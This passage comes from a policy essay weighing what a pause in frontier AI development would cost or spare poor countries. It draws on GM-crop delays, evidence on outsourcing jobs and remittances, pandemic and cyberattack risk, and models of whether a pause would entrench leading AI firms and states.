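The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute the start date. In 2016 they found that Golden Rice had done poorly in test plots in the Philippines and that its developers had not applied for approval there. Activists destroyed one plot in 2013, but WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* quotes Stone as saying that GM opponents "have not been the problem". Nobody knew how well badly undernourished children would absorb the beta-carotene. The Philippines had also sharply reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. Stone and Glover later surveyed and interviewed more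 than 115 Filipino rice farmers, and Stone saw no clear way for the rice to reach poor children, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had itself slowed the breeding. Each genetic change needed its own costly approval, so developers bred a single version into local varieties instead of testing many in parallel. Wesseler and Zilberman also argued that the deficiency remained widespread in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite other remedies.

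That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a good variety of the rice would have been ready in 2002. Caution can be blamed only for the years after a good variety would otherwise have been ready. Its effect is clearer in later years. The Philippines approved planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing the precautionary principle. Bangladesh has left an application undecided since 2017.

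A newer estimate, from Olvera's (2026) *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard*, has similar problems. It attributes about 106,000 child deaths in 11 countries between 2006 and 2024 to the delay, 79,000 of them in India. The model allows for the vitamin A supplements that many children already get, but it assumes that the rice was ready by 2005 and that a campaign led by Greenpeace caused the whole delay. It also assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives storage, though one of its sources measured about 13% after ten weeks. With 13%, the same formula gives about 40,000 deaths.

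The same doubts apply to estimates of how many people would die because of a pause. Those estimates also depend on when a cure would have been ready and how many people would have used it.

#### European rules and African farmers

The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, then introduced strict rules on labelling and tracing them. European shoppers gave up little, since they already had plenty of cheap food. African governments had more at stake, but many followed Europe's lead, partly because they feared losing European buyers.

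In 2002, when nearly 3 million Zambians were short of food, their government refused American maize that might have been genetically modified (GM). It cited doubts about safety and a fear that GM grain would contaminate crops and damage exports to Europe. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012 after a French study linked GM maize to tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted until 2022.

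Some setbacks had causes other than Europe. Burkina Faso began growing insect-resistant GM cotton in 2008 but stopped in 2016 because the fibres were too short to fetch a good price.

Estimates of African farmers' losses are uncertain. Wesseler, Zilberman and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that delaying an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria by one year would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to 100 to 3,000 deaths. Nigeria approved the crop in 2019.

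India and Bangladesh are a more direct comparison. An Indian company developed an insect-resistant aubergine, but India blocked it in 2010. Bangladesh approved it in 2013, and a randomised trial there later found that the crop raised yields by more than 40% and reduced pesticide spending. Bangladesh could go ahead because the seed already existed. Under a global halt to AI training, a poor country that disagreed could not make the same choice, because nobody would have built the model it wanted.

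## Which losses would a pause spare poor countries?

AI can harm poor countries as well as help them, and a pause would delay or prevent some of the harm. Rich countries may use AI to do work they now buy from poor ones. Poor countries may also suffer more than others when AI causes an accident or helps someone carry out an attack.

Lost exports can hurt a country even if AI is perfectly safe. They therefore reduce the cost of a pause in the safe case, where a country otherwise loses only *G*, the gains that the pause delays. Let *J* be the trade losses that the pause spares the country. If *p* is still the probability of the harmful case and *H* the damage spared in it, the expected cost of the pause becomes

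(1 − *p*) × (*G* − *J*) − *p* × *H*

With the invented values used earlier (*G* = 10, *H* = 40 and *p* = 10%), a *J* of 3 lowers the cost from 5 to 2.3.

### How AI in rich countries can hurt exporters

Companies send customer calls to Manila because wages are lower there. Suppose a call costs an American bank $10 with an agent in Ohio, $4 with one in Manila and $1 with an AI model. The bank would use the model instead of Manila agents for every call it could finish alone. The other calls would still need people, who would still be cheaper to employ in Manila.

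AI that only assists agents does less harm. If it raised productivity by 15%, as it did among customer-support agents in the Philippines, a call centre could handle the same calls with 13% fewer people. The centre could keep everyone if clients sent 15% more calls, which they might do if prices fell.

Factories could leave for a similar reason. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour to make goods for export. If a robot can sew a shirt for the same price anywhere, the manufacturer saves time and shipping costs by putting the robot near its customers. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites an estimate that automation could eliminate as many as 60% of Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2030. But Bangladeshi factories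 are installing machines that cut cloth and inspect fabric, so some of those jobs could disappear while the exports continue. A halt to frontier training would not prevent job losses from machines that already work.

AI could also draw investment away from poor countries. If it raised the return on an American project from 8% to 12%, it would be harder to raise money for a Kenyan factory offering 10%. The World Bank expects AI to favour countries that already have plenty of capital. So far, though, some of the money has gone to poorer countries. Data centres received more than a fifth of the world's foreign investment in new facilities in 2025, and India, Brazil, Thailand and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients.

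### What has happened to exporters so far

Indian IT companies are under pressure but have not collapsed. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More For Less* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts and that the companies increasingly charge for results instead of hours worked. Results for July to September slightly beat low forecasts, but a broader recovery may have to wait until the financial year that starts in April 2027, partly because of AI, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Sangeetha's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026) reports that the research firm Crisil expects revenue and staff growth to stay weak this year and next.

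Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these companies, still increased its quarterly revenue by 2.4% in a year, to $7.642 billion. Its AI work now brings in $3.1 billion a year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that TCS also kept an operating margin of 24%, and its rival Infosys kept one of 21%.

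The employment figures conflict. India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is only about 1% of their staff. Experts cited in Das's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026) doubt that steady demand has returned. But the staffing firm Xpheno found a 3% fall at major technology companies in 2026, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Xpheno looked at IT and engineering departments, which may explain part of the difference.

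The evidence of harm is stronger for people looking for their first job. Since ChatGPT's release, South Asian job listings in the occupations that AI can most easily replace have fallen by about 20% relative to other occupations, according to the World Bank (2025). Across all occupations, the Bank attributes a fall of only 1.6% to generative AI. The decline was larger at local branches of multinational companies, which can easily move work between countries, than at local firms. AI-related jobs grew from 2.9% to 6.5% of listings between January 2023 and March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* A graduate who can't find clerical work may not qualify for the AI-related jobs.

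A country's export income can also grow while its graduates lose jobs. The World Bank (2026) found that as outsourcing firms in South Asia rapidly adopted AI, their exports surged but their younger, fairly skilled workers lost jobs.

Other countries have fewer alternatives than India. Outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, finance, professional services and IT provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built up service exports in a region where some countries have youth unemployment above 25%.

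The large losses that some economists predicted have not appeared in the wider data. A study of job adverts in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025 found that ChatGPT had reduced demand for easily replaced roles in high-income countries. In the other countries, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some studies of offshoring found that AI made companies more productive and so led them to send more service work abroad, while others found no effect. Another found that clients outsourced less work to freelancers on online platforms. AI can also help exporters by making translation and logistics cheaper. The World Trade Organization estimates that it could increase world trade by 34–37% by 2040, so *J* should include only exporters' losses net of such gains.

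### How many jobs are at risk?

Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation and could make people much more productive in another 16.2%, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). In high-income countries, the figures are 14.2% and 18.7%. Poorer countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every one it could replace, while rich countries have 1.3. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a pause would protect a smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones, but delay improvements to nearly as large a share.

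However, poor countries may lose jobs to AI before they see its benefits. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* describes research for the World Bank's 2026 report. The research found that people in poorer countries whose jobs AI could replace are often already online, but many of those it could help lack a reliable connection. If, for example, only a third of the workers AI could help were able to use it, it would improve 5.4% of jobs, slightly more than the 4.5% it threatens.

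The threatened jobs are also better than average. Many are formal office jobs held by women and young people, and they have long been a way out of poverty. In India, white-collar workers make up 14% of the workforce but earn 30% of all wages, according to Murugan and colleagues. If India lost 1% of its jobs and they were all white-collar, it would usually lose more than 1% of its wages.

Estimates vary with the definition of risk. Another World Bank measure counts jobs that are highly exposed to AI and unlikely to benefit from it. By that measure, 7% of jobs in South Asia are at risk, compared with 15% in other emerging markets.

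All these figures describe what current AI could do. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, AI could affect a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035, for better or worse. If AI could also do manual work, the share would exceed half, because it would include many factory and farm jobs. A pause before that advance would protect more jobs than a later one, but it would also delay the economic growth that such AI could bring.

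### A study of 141 countries

Murugan and colleagues calculated how exposed each country's workforce is to AI, starting with International Labour Organization scores that estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. To produce the scores, researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge a sample of 2,861 tasks from a Polish database of nearly 30,000. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model extended them to other tasks.

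Murugan and colleagues combined these scores with the number of people in 40 broad groups of occupations. If *c*ⱼ is the number of people in group *j* and *e*ⱼ is the group's score, a country's exposure is

*n* = Σ(*c*ⱼ × *e*ⱼ) / Σ*c*ⱼ

If 90% of a country's workers are farmers with a score of 0.1 and 10% are clerks with a score of 0.6, the country's exposure is 0.09 + 0.06, or 0.15. Actual exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a large financial industry. The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation between countries.

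Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, women's exposure is about a third higher than men's. In India and Pakistan, where many women work on farms or in household businesses, men are more exposed.

A high score means that AI could affect much of the work, which may raise wages or eliminate jobs. The method also assumes that each occupation involves the same tasks in every country, although a clerk in Kampala may work on paper while one in Warsaw uses a computer.

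#### Money from workers abroad

AI can also reduce incomes in a country where few people use it, because many families depend on relatives who work elsewhere. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion from workers abroad in 2024, equal to 48% of its output. In 2021, the latest year with a breakdown by country, 79% of this money came from Russia. Tajikistan's direct exposure to AI is 0.222, higher than that of only about a fifth of the countries studied, while Russia's is 0.298. When Murugan and colleagues included money from abroad, Tajikistan's figure rose to 0.300, which is higher than the direct exposure of three-quarters of countries.

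That probably overstates the immediate danger. The calculation uses the Russian workforce's average exposure for Tajik migrants, but many of them work in construction, which AI can't yet do. They could still lose work if Russian office staff earned less and bought fewer homes.

Eighteen of the 19 countries where money sent home by workers abroad equals more than a tenth of output became more exposed on this measure. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, this money equals about a quarter of output, and more than 80% of it comes from the United States. The study has no exposure figure for Saudi Arabia, a major source of income for families in South Asia, so it may miss part of the risk to them.

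### Accidents and attacks

A disaster that killed everyone would affect rich and poor countries alike, but a smaller one would harm poor countries more. A country with few doctors, computer specialists or reliable public institutions has less chance of stopping an outbreak or repairing a damaged network.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Travellers took the virus to richer countries, where hospitals isolated the few patients and stopped it from spreading. If AI helped someone design a dangerous virus, countries with weak hospitals might again lose control of the outbreak first. They might also wait longest for a vaccine, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines.

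COVID-19 is less clear evidence. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to 14.9 million additional deaths in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries, with about 43% of the world's people, had 53% of these deaths. Low-income countries, with about 9% of the people, had 4%, probably because their populations are young, though many deaths there go unrecorded. An engineered virus might kill young people too. Expert rankings of preparedness were also a poor guide to death rates. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, but the country went on to have one of the highest death rates among rich countries.

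Weak computer security has already cost poor countries money. In 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. They stole $81 million. A police investigator said the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10. AI that finds security flaws could make such attacks cheaper. It could also help defenders, but only if they install the fixes, and an office with old or unlicensed software may never receive them.

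Poor countries have some protection from cyberattacks. A clinic with paper records has little for a hacker to steal or lock, and criminals can usually demand more money from a hospital in Chicago. This protection weakens as poor countries move their banking, identity records and health services online. Someone in Kenya who keeps their savings in mobile money could lose access to all of them in a cyberattack.

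Abungu and colleagues also fear that AI could worsen wars and strengthen repressive governments. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020. Communication technology can spread faster than the ability to control its misuse, as it did in Myanmar. The share of people online there rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and social media spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. But the violence had deeper political causes, and a slower spread of internet access would also have denied people news and work.

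Whether a pause would save more lives than it lost depends partly on how much it reduced the risk of a pandemic. Suppose an AI-enabled pandemic would kill 1% of the roughly 4 billion people in poor countries, or 40 million. In the tuberculosis example, delaying a new medicine by a year led to 126,000 deaths. A one-year pause that caused this delay would save more lives in poor countries than it lost if it reduced the probability of such a pandemic by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If the pause delayed ten equally useful medicines, the reduction would have to exceed about 3 points.

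The reduction must last, because a pause that only delayed the pandemic by a year would save few lives unless people used the extra year to prepare.

### Would a pause prevent these losses or postpone them?

Halting training would leave current models in use, so much of the pressure on Indian IT companies would continue. It would spare exporters only the additional losses that better models would cause. Halting deployment would protect more jobs, but it would also take away tools that people in poor countries already use.

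The Philippines has 1.3 million outsourcing workers. Suppose current AI eliminates 3% of their jobs each year and better models would raise the rate to 8%. After a two-year training halt, the industry would have 123,000 more jobs than it would have had otherwise. If the rate then rose to 8%, each later job loss would be delayed by about 15 months. Most of the losses would only be postponed, but the affected workers would earn wages for longer, and those who retired or changed careers during the delay would avoid being laid off.

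Accidents and attacks are different because researchers might find a lasting solution, such as a way to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. But better safeguards would do little about dangerous open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

Poor countries could use a pause to reduce the damage themselves, and some measures are quick. In 2020 Togo took about ten days to set up a system that sent emergency payments to informal workers by mobile phone. Other governments could prepare similar payments for people who lose outsourcing work. Hospitals and banks could back up their data, replace unsafe equipment and practise working without their computers.

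Other measures take much longer. Training a doctor takes at least six years, and building a new industry that could employ a million people might take decades. The Center for Global Development recommends better electricity, internet access and job training, but warns that many poor governments lack the money for retraining and unemployment support. These governments may also need new taxes on capital if AI reduces the share of income that goes to wages. If a government can't pay for any of this, a pause would mostly delay the same losses.

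## Would a pause freeze the lead of today's AI firms and states?

A pause could spare poor countries some harm and still leave them worse off in the long run if it made the lead of today's AI firms and states permanent. Some critics fear that a pause would protect incumbents, the firms and states ahead in AI when it begins, from everyone trying to overtake them. Others fear that a slowdown would hand America's lead to China. The two groups mostly have different rules in mind.

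### Who expects a pause to entrench the leaders?

In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) argues on behalf of developing countries that efforts to contain AI "would cement the power of large rich-world incumbents" and hold back young AI firms elsewhere. In his view, these efforts include calls for a pause, the UK's AI Safety Summit, and proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

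Countries with large AI industries worry mainly about misuse, such as weapons, disinformation and loss of control. Developing countries worry more about what LaForge calls "missed use", the loss of AI's benefits for farming, health and schooling, so for them a delay is a harm rather than a protection. Rich countries also write most of the rules. Of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa.

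LaForge's own figures suggest that a frontier halt would directly stop few firms in poor countries. He counts 109 important AI models, only two of them from the global South, both Egyptian. His warning about licences is stronger. If testing and legal work cost $5 million per licence, a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on a licence, while a Nairobi start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 50%.

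*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) cites American critics who make a similar argument about their own market. They say slowing the largest companies could consolidate those companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

Companies that depend on open-weight models object to limits on releasing them. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies warned that "premature restrictions" on such models would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (quoted in Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). These companies are industry insiders. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so it gains when more firms and countries try to build it.

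China's government also objects to rules set by a few. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). When the heads of American companies called for a slowdown in September, another spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he said that no single country or enterprise could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). China is one of the two leading AI powers, so it has self-interested as well as principled reasons to oppose American rules.

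### What does a lead consist of?

A leading firm has better models and more chips, money and customers than its rivals. A halt to training would affect each of these advantages differently.

| Part of the lead | During a halt to training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Shrinks | Followers can improve up to the limit, while leaders can't go past it |
| Chips | Grows in number, and sometimes in proportion | Data centres under construction still open, and export controls slow some buyers |
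| Talent | Shrinks slowly | Researchers change jobs and take their know-how with them |
| Data | Grows | The firms with the most users collect the most conversations and corrections |
| Customers | Could go either way | Similar models make switching easy, but habits and contracts make it harder |
| Money | Grows for profitable firms, shrinks for others | Sales continue while spending on new training falls |

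The 2023 open letter proposed a six-month cap on AI capability at the level of GPT-4. Only OpenAI had reached that level, so Google, Anthropic and everyone else could have continued until they matched it. Elon Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter. The pause would have reduced OpenAI's lead and given xAI time to start catching up.

A compute threshold can have the opposite effect. Suppose the leading firm trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations just before governments ban training runs above 10²⁶. The firm keeps its model, but nobody else may use as much compute to match it. A follower has to wait until better algorithms achieve the same result with a fifth of the compute. If the leader's model used *m* times the threshold, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *a* each year, the wait in years is

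ln *m* / ln *a*

With *m* = 5 and *a* = 3, followers wait about a year and a half. The wait would be shorter if leaders had to publish their algorithms, as Plan A requires, and longer if leaders kept them secret.

Followers also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Leading firms' terms of service forbid competitors from doing this, and laws that helped enforce the ban would slow followers further. A rule that only delays releases could hide the leaders' progress. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, points out that firms can release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much.

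Financially, a pause would favour firms that can live on their sales. Karpf notes that Anthropic has reported two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to go public. A start-up that has borrowed to train its first frontier model would have nothing comparable to sell during a halt. Poor countries have few firms with large reserves. According to LaForge, American AI companies attracted $335 billion in private investment between 2013 and 2023, 30 times as much as Indian ones.

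During a pause, talent and data may become more evenly spread among rich firms but not among countries. A researcher who leaves OpenAI is more likely to join another company in San Francisco than one in Lagos. However, developers in Lagos can record and check conversations in Hausa or Yoruba more easily than an American firm can. A pause would give them time to do this if someone paid for the work.

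### What happens to a lead while compute keeps growing?

Firms could keep buying chips throughout a halt to training. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built two models of this situation in late 2026. The models take several judgements from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. In them, the follower is six months behind the leader and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. These numbers are assumptions about a scenario rather than measurements.

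Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, first explains why a follower six months behind needs twice that long to catch up:

1. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader.
2. Its own research adds a steady amount each month, *a*. Copying closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap.
3. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less left to copy each month.
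4. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which is slow.

If research speed stays constant and the gap at the start is *G*, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

In the full scenario, where research speeds up over time, copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months instead of 12.

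The same mechanism lets a leader slow down sharply without losing first place. At full speed, the leader devotes half of its compute to making models more capable. It needs to devote only about 0.86% to stay ahead indefinitely, because a follower that depends on copying slows down too, though the lead becomes very small. This supports the critics' claim about pacing, since a leader that sets its own pace can choose one just fast enough to stay in front.

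If both countries stop improving their models, the gap in ability stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Compute quadruples in a year, so research could go twice as fast. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months.

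The lead, measured in time, therefore shrinks even though nobody's models have improved. For a follower with as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time would fall from 4.4 months to 1.2 over the same two years. Gan uses this result to ask how long an agreement could last. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both figures depend on invented values for what each country gains from cooperating.

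#### The restart

The compute a leading lab accumulates during a pause matters most when the pause ends. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers an AI lab that spent half of its compute on capability research before waiting a year. Its total compute has since quadrupled, so it could repeat its original programme at the original speed with an eighth of the total and use the rest for safety research and customers. But only a rule would stop the lab from putting half of its compute back into capability research and going twice as fast.

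After a longer pause, AI progress would speed up sharply. The full scenario runs from AI that can automate the coding behind AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months. After a three-year pause in which compute kept doubling, it would take only 3.6 months. In Gan's example, the leader wins even against a follower that cheated throughout the pause and overtook it, because the follower's research is much slower.

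Stored compute thus shrinks the leader's margin but doesn't necessarily change who finishes first. The size of the leader's advantage depends largely on whether followers can buy chips as quickly as leaders. Suppose a leader has four times as much compute as a follower. If both quadruple their compute in a year, the ratio stays at four. If export controls allow the follower only to double, the ratio rises to eight, and by the square-root rule the leader's advantage in research speed rises from 2 to 2.8 times.

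Gan also tests ways to slow a follower down. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9 months. Secrecy may therefore protect a lead at least as well as chip controls, although the two changes aren't equally difficult to make.

Neither model includes countries outside the race, but the copying rule gives a rough idea of their position. Gan's follower closes about 10.6% of the gap each month by copying. A country that copied at that rate and did no frontier research would close half of the gap in six and a half months and 90% in less than two years, but never all of it. Most poor countries lack the chips and engineers to copy that quickly. A halt would still narrow the gap between the AI models available to them and the best in the world, but they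 would continue to depend on whoever made those models.

This assumes that compute keeps growing, and Gan treats that growth as fixed in advance. If a halt scared off investors, or the agreement limited new data centres, the leaders would have much less accumulated compute when they restarted.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would make the United States lose on both fronts. Inspections and the power to recall a model would discourage American firms from releasing open weights, where China already leads. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and Leavy says the developing world's growing use of Chinese AI gives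 China "huge leverage".

In Gan's scenario, an American halt without China would use up the American lead in about a year. The safety rules under discussion would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the rules would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to join. Neither point addresses the fear that America would lose its lead if its firms alone slowed down for a long time.

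A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. *America First* suggests that if foreign open-weight models depend heavily on American advances, they would improve more slowly too, and American firms could keep their lead. Gan's 81% would fit this view but isn't independent evidence, because it follows from the assumed catch-up time.

Technology companies have a financial reason to stress the Chinese threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump, just after his 2025 inauguration, that America "Must Win the AI War". This motive is a reason to check the size of the lead before accepting that there is no time for safety rules, though it doesn't show that the threat is false.

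Amodei hopes to avoid the trade-off by coordinating the pace of development, which he argues could gain time without giving up America's lead. In his second essay, he would also keep the export controls on China. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in an essay on where AI might stand in 2028, which says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. Combining slower development with export controls answers Leavy's fear but strengthens the other one, because if American firms slow down while chip controls hold China back, the order of states stays much as it is.

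China would have little reason to sign an agreement that froze the US lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Gan's numbers also support this view. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI, and the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. If the leader expected 60%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would be worth keeping for only 2.9 months.

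In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also doubts that the United States can rely on its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead lasts, so an international deal is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause research immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, the project would resume research as slowly as it safely could.

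### Export rules that already divide countries

Governments can decide who gets advanced AI without a pause. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that a government can steer AI by controlling chips. Few other industries give one country so much control. In 2024 Nvidia, an American company, had as much as 95% of the AI chip market, according to LaForge.

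In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, all of them rich, could buy chips with few limits.
- About 120 countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, got national ceilings of roughly 50,000 top chips over three years, with exemptions for small orders and approved companies.
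- Countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. This group included China and Russia, but also the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Sudan.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the strongest closed models, but not those of open models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

Most poor countries would never have reached the ceiling of 50,000 chips, though India might have. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $1.5 billion, more than a tenth of Malawi's annual output. For Congo, Somalia and Sudan, the problem was that a list written to stop arms sales also determined whether universities and hospitals could buy computers.

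The deals that followed favoured countries with far more money to invest than Kenya. In November 2025 the United States allowed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. The next month, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the American government received 25% of the revenue.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Exporters must register in advance until the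 final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A developer in Nairobi who has already downloaded Qwen would notice no change. But a Kenyan bank that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, to keep customer records in the country, might have to wait for Beijing's permission. Future open-weight releases could also depend on how freely China grants the simpler licences. Poor countries that turned to Chinese models to avoid American rules would then depend on China's rules for access.

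### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known treaty that gives some countries rights it denies to others. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the countries that have it promise to share, and the five countries with nuclear weapons under the treaty promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

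The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Poor countries that gave up weapons they could hardly afford benefited because their neighbours gave them up too.

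They also received some peaceful nuclear technology. With the IAEA's help, Zanzibar used radiation to sterilise male tsetse flies, which spread a deadly cattle disease, and by 1997 had eliminated the flies from its main island. But Africa still has only one nuclear power station, in South Africa. High costs and small electricity grids explain much of this, but exporting countries also restricted sensitive technology, even for treaty members, after India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 they exempted India, which had never signed the treaty.

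Disarmament is the goal of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that has fallen furthest short. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and still has about 12,000. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Countries without nuclear weapons lost much of their leverage in 1995, when the NPT's original 25-year term ended and its members extended it indefinitely. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

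An AI agreement would repeat the nuclear treaty's unequal structure if it let a few named states continue frontier work and barred everyone else. A pause that also stopped the leaders would be fairer in that respect, since the treaty never stopped its five recognized nuclear states from improving their weapons. But a country would lose more by going without advanced AI than by going without nuclear weapons, because a rule against advanced AI could cover the same model that helps a nurse.

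### Which designs entrench firms, and which entrench states?

A firm can lose its lead while its home country keeps one. If Anthropic fell behind Google, the United States would still be ahead.

| Design | Effect on leading firms | Effect on leading states |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability, with open-weight releases still legal | Rivals catch up | Other countries get models close to the best, but not the means to build them |
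| Compute threshold below the level leaders have already used | Existing leaders keep an advantage until algorithms improve | Their home states keep it too |
| Expensive licences for every developer | Small firms fall behind | Countries with rich firms gain |
| Slower American pace without chip controls or a deal | American firms lose ground | China gains on the United States |
| Slower American pace with chip controls | American firms probably keep their lead | The United States probably keeps its lead |
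| Halt with no limits on data centres | Firms with the most chips restart fastest | Their home states do too |

A pause would most entrench today's leading firms if it imposed high fixed costs or let those firms choose the speed of development. Amodei argues that his company can raise safety standards across the industry more effectively if it leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Even if he is right about safety, his rivals have reason to want someone else to set the pace, which is a difficulty for his proposal.

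For states, chips matter most. A capability cap could leave five or ten firms with equally good models, but if they were all American or Chinese, Nigeria would have more sellers to choose from but no more power over what they sold. Outside controls could also concentrate power in governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of "bad lock-in", meaning lasting harmful values or conditions such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under an international halt and high if the US government races to build advanced AI and control it alone. These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a halt.

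Poor countries would have the most influence before they signed an agreement and whenever it came up for renewal, so those would be the best times for them to bargain over who may restart AI development and who can use the chips that have accumulated by then.

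## Would an unrestrained race concentrate the gains more?

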